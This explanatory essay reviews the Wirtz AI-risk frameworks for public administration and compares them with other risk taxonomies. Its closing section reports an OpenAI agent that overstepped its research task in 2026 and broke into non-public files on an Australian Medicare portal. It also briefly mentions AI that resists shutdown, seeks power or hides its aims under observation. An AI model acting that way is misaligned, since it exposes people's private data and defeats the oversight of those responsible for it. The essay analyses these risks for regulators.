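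Participation also seems to have moved, from the first step of the 2020 process to one of the social and ethical guidelines in Burnett-Davis's account of the 2022 framework. If officials consult those guidelines only after they have identified a social or ethical risk, citizens will have no say in what counts as a risk. A city can avoid this by inviting tenants and applicants to help draw up the list of risks.

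The 2022 version appears to be the one still in use. MIT's March 2025 slide deck covers 65 documents, including the 2020 and 2022 articles but no later version by the same authors. Burnett-Davis also worked from the 2022 article in 2025. A general collection like MIT's could miss a revision written only for specialists in public administration. But Wirtz has remained in contact with the field, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative thanks him for feedback on its repository.

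## How the framework has been received and how it compares with other risk taxonomies

The 2020 article is one of the most cited classifications of AI risk. In May 2024, Slattery and colleagues looked up Google Scholar citation counts for the 43 documents they had collected by then. The Dark Sides article had 209 citations, the fourth-highest total, behind two papers on language models by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (644 and 340) and a 2023 article on ChatGPT (217).

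Older articles have had longer to collect citations. The 2020 article ranked eighth by citations per year, with 42, and the 2022 article had 18. Both figures are respectable for public administration, which has far fewer researchers than the study of language models.

### What citing authors take from it

A citation of the 2020 article doesn't necessarily mean that its framework was used. For example, the editors of a special issue on the dark sides of AI in electronic markets sorted AI's harms into those affecting individuals, organisations and society. They cited the article only on harms to society, as a source on law, moral dilemmas and discrimination. They took items from its list of challenges but did not use its layers or regulatory process.

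Slattery and colleagues also used the framework as a source of risks. They cite it on wrongly rejected loan applications, unfair hiring, and how hard it is to say who is responsible for a decision when nobody can follow how the AI reached it. They also cite it on how hard it is to give a machine ethical standards when ideas of right and wrong vary between cultures and over time.

Burnett-Davis relied much more heavily on the Wirtz frameworks, but she used those from 2019 and 2022 and didn't cite the 2020 article. She used the 2019 model to describe the challenges facing public bodies. She sorted the themes of her 26 articles with the 2022 framework, which she chose because it links risks to guidelines. She found a gap between frameworks and practice, and her own study is also conceptual. She wanted to learn how such models could work for a local government agency in California, but she drew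 only on published literature and didn't test a model in an agency.

Some newer work on the same subject does not cite Wirtz. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework for ministries, courts and regulators that have to deal with the most capable AI systems. The paper has only nine references, so the omission could be chance, but it shows that an author writing for the same officials can now start from other work.

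These are only four of the hundreds of works that cite or could have cited the 2020 article. None of the four uses its regulatory process, which was its main addition to the 2019 model.

### Criticism of the evidence

Critics have mostly objected to studies of AI in the public sector in general, without singling out this framework. Burnett-Davis reports that Tangi and colleagues complained in 2023 that such studies are mainly theoretical and offer few insights into how offices use AI.

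The complaint applies to the 2020 framework because Wirtz and colleagues drew its challenges from publications, as they had for the 2019 model. The list would therefore omit a problem that no scholar had studied, even if every caseworker knew about it.

The best reply is that Tangi and colleagues found the 2019 model usable in their own case study. The 2020 framework kept three of that model's groups, so its list of challenges has some indirect support from practice. Its layers and regulatory process have no such support because they weren't part of the 2019 model.

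The criticism also gives officials little reason to switch to a rival framework. Most of the 43 documents didn't describe their methods in any detail. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the way they do, and that their database doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. Xavier doesn't test his proposed framework empirically either.

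A narrower criticism is that hardly anyone in this literature says what a risk is. Only three of the 43 documents define the term, and neither Wirtz article is among them. Steimers and Schneider (2022) define risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, and Tan and colleagues (2022) as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give a rough formula:

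Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, such as a program that breaks into websites. In this example, exposure is how much of an office's data the program can reach over the internet, and vulnerability is how easily it can get in. If any of the three is zero, there is no risk. An office that can do nothing about the program can still reduce its exposure by taking its files offline.

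The missing definition of risk is easier to excuse in the 2020 article, which is about challenges, than in the 2022 article, which sorts risks. Without a definition, two officials can agree that "violation of privacy" belongs on the list but disagree about whether to rank it by how many people it affects, how much it harms each of them, or how likely it is to happen.

### Other ways to sort the same risks

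The 2020 and 2022 frameworks sort problems roughly by area of life or field of expertise. Other classifications use different principles, and each makes a different task easier.

For the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues adapted their taxonomy of causes from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy and their taxonomy of harms from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 paper. They coded a batch of risks, changed the categories where something didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now divides the harms into 24 subdomains within seven domains:

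- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

An official can use the two taxonomies together to search the repository's database. A pension agency that is about to buy a chatbot could look up only the discrimination risks that arise before anyone uses the system, then ask the vendor about each. In the 2024 version, authors presented 88% of unfair discrimination risks as unintentional and 93% of large-scale disinformation and surveillance risks as intentional. An agency would need careful testing to guard against unintentional risks and investigators to guard against intentional ones. These percentages measure how authors describe risks, not how often the harms occur.

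The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, has a much shorter scheme. As Xavier explains, it sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into *malicious use*, *malfunctions* and *systemic risks*. At the pension agency, a criminal cloning an official's voice to get a pensioner's bank details is malicious use. The agency's chatbot giving someone the wrong retirement date is a malfunction. If the agency relies on its software for so long that none of its staff can calculate a pension without it, that's a systemic risk.

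This grouping helps an official work out who has to act. The police can pursue the criminal and the vendor can correct the chatbot, but neither can restore the staff's skills. But the categories are too broad to use as a checklist. "Malfunction" covers both a chatbot that gives everyone the wrong date and one that makes mistakes only with foreign names.

Xavier shows how an institution might build on the three groups. The institution would classify each use of AI by type of risk, by how sensitive the sector is and by whether an error can be reversed. It would also decide in advance which patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, an independent review or suspension of the system. The pension agency could decide, for instance, to switch the chatbot off after it gives ten wrong dates in a month. Officials then wouldn't have to argue about the threshold while complaints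 are coming in.

Valle-Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the negative impacts of artificial intelligence in government*, wrote for the same readers as Wirtz. They derived 14 topics from a systematic literature review, in five sociotechnical categories, which treat technology, people and institutions as parts of one system. They conclude that political, legal and institutional factors are the main drivers of AI's dark side in government, and data and technology also contribute.

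That emphasis encourages officials to look for causes in their own institution. The full-repayment rule in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which matched none of the ten challenges of 2020, would fit easily among legal and institutional causes. But the conclusion about main drivers needs some caution, because a literature review reflects only what researchers have published, and scholars of government write a lot about institutions.

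| Classification | Sorts by | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 framework | Society, law and ethics | Moving from a problem to a decision about regulation |
| 2022 framework | Area of life or field of expertise | Finding a guideline for a type of risk |
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause and, separately, type of harm | Searching a large collection of published risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | How the harm comes about | Working out who has to act |
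| Valle-Cruz and colleagues | Sociotechnical source | Finding causes inside a public institution |

An official could reasonably use several of these. The pension agency might search the MIT database before buying the chatbot, then look up a guideline in the 2022 framework for each serious risk it found. It would still have to decide how much harm to accept for quicker service. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) offers a framework for assessing and weighing harm and benefit in that decision.

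### How much each Wirtz article covers

In their 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues checked which of their 23 subdomains each document covered. They later added a 24th, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

| | 2020 article | 2022 article | Average document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomains covered, out of 23 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Share of the seven domains covered | 71% | 86% | 65% |

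The 2020 article covers about an average number of subdomains. The 2022 article is among the broadest, since only two of the 43 documents covered more, and the most any document covered was 16.

The comparison is a little unfair to the 2020 article. Slattery and colleagues put each risk into the single subdomain that fitted it best, so a list of ten challenges could hardly have scored much above ten. A low score also doesn't mean that a work is poor. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper on testing AI models for extreme risks covers only two subdomains because it concentrates on a few dangers.

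The scores also measure how closely a framework matches other publications more than how well it covers actual risks. Slattery and colleagues built their categories from the same literature they then scored, so a risk missing from all of that literature would not lower any framework's score.

None of the ten challenges in the 2020 list concerns criminals who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks, or the energy and water that data centres consume. More than half of the documents cover the subdomain that includes cyberattacks, and about a third cover environmental harm.

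The 2022 article includes some less common subjects, such as the danger of an AI arms race between states. Slattery and colleagues cite the article on this risk, which they place under competitive dynamics, a subdomain that only 12% of their documents cover.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites and running programs, without a person directing each one. This agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*) and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

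OpenAI disclosed the breach only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The company has said the incident was unintentional. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the government was also responsible for some of the delay.

The government then ordered a rapid review. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also plans an AI safety regulator, as ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The plans include "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

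The 2020 framework fits the breach better than it fit the Dutch affair, because here a government was trying to regulate someone else's AI. Three of the ten challenges apply directly. Governance of autonomous systems covers what an agent may do on a website whose owner hasn't invited it. Responsibility and accountability covers who answers for an intrusion that the company says it never intended, and privacy and safety covers the non-public files. The list is weaker on protecting a government's own websites from AI run by others. An official could put that under "safety", but the heading is too vague to prompt the idea.

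*Loss of control*, the first technological risk in the 2022 framework, is a closer match. The corresponding guideline, to keep control of AI systems while installing and running them, is good advice for OpenAI but little help to Services Australia, the breached agency, which had not installed or run the AI agent. The legal guidelines fit better. They recommend creating a supervisory authority, which Australia now plans to do, and filling gaps in the law, which the government is considering doing through a "failure to prevent" offence. The match is only modest evidence for the framework, since guidelines this general would fit most responses to most incidents.

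The breach is also hard to place in the other classifications. In the safety report's scheme, it resembles malicious use because someone's computer system was hacked, but there is no sign of a malicious person, so "malfunction" is the nearest group. In the MIT causal taxonomy, the responsible entity is clearly the AI, but the intent is harder to code. OpenAI says it didn't intend the breach, but Slattery and colleagues call an outcome intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and an agent looking for health data may well have expected to find some behind the barrier.

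Their domain taxonomy has separate subdomains for AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users and for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. The distinction is useful to a regulator because testing before release can show that an agent is able to break into a portal without showing whether it will do so during an ordinary research task.

The 2022 article covers AI that acts against its operator's intentions. Slattery and colleagues cite it on systems that might resist being shut down, seek power, or hide their aims while people are watching. The Medicare agent's behavior may have been less extreme. Because the review's findings are secret, the public can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the limits of its task or ignored them.

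None of the headings in the 2020 framework would lead an official to plan for a system that departs from proper instructions. The closest are the governance of autonomous systems and the compatibility of AI and human value judgements, but both rest on the assumption that the main work is deciding what a system should do.

There's a good argument that this hardly matters in a tool for administrators, who don't train AI models and can't correct a model's aims. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, Services Australia could do little about the hazard, but it could have reduced the exposure by moving the non-public files elsewhere and the vulnerability by securing the portal. Both measures would work equally well against a human hacker.

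The argument holds for the staff who run a portal, but not for those who write the rules. An official who thinks only of hackers will write a law against deliberate break-ins, which may apply to nobody in a case like this one. An offence of failing to prevent harm usually avoids that problem, because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

Reporting rules also depend on the category. The review, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". If another agent tried to enter the portal and failed, no data would be lost, so a company required to report only breaches could stay silent. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover the attempt, and the regulator would hear about the agent before it got in somewhere else.
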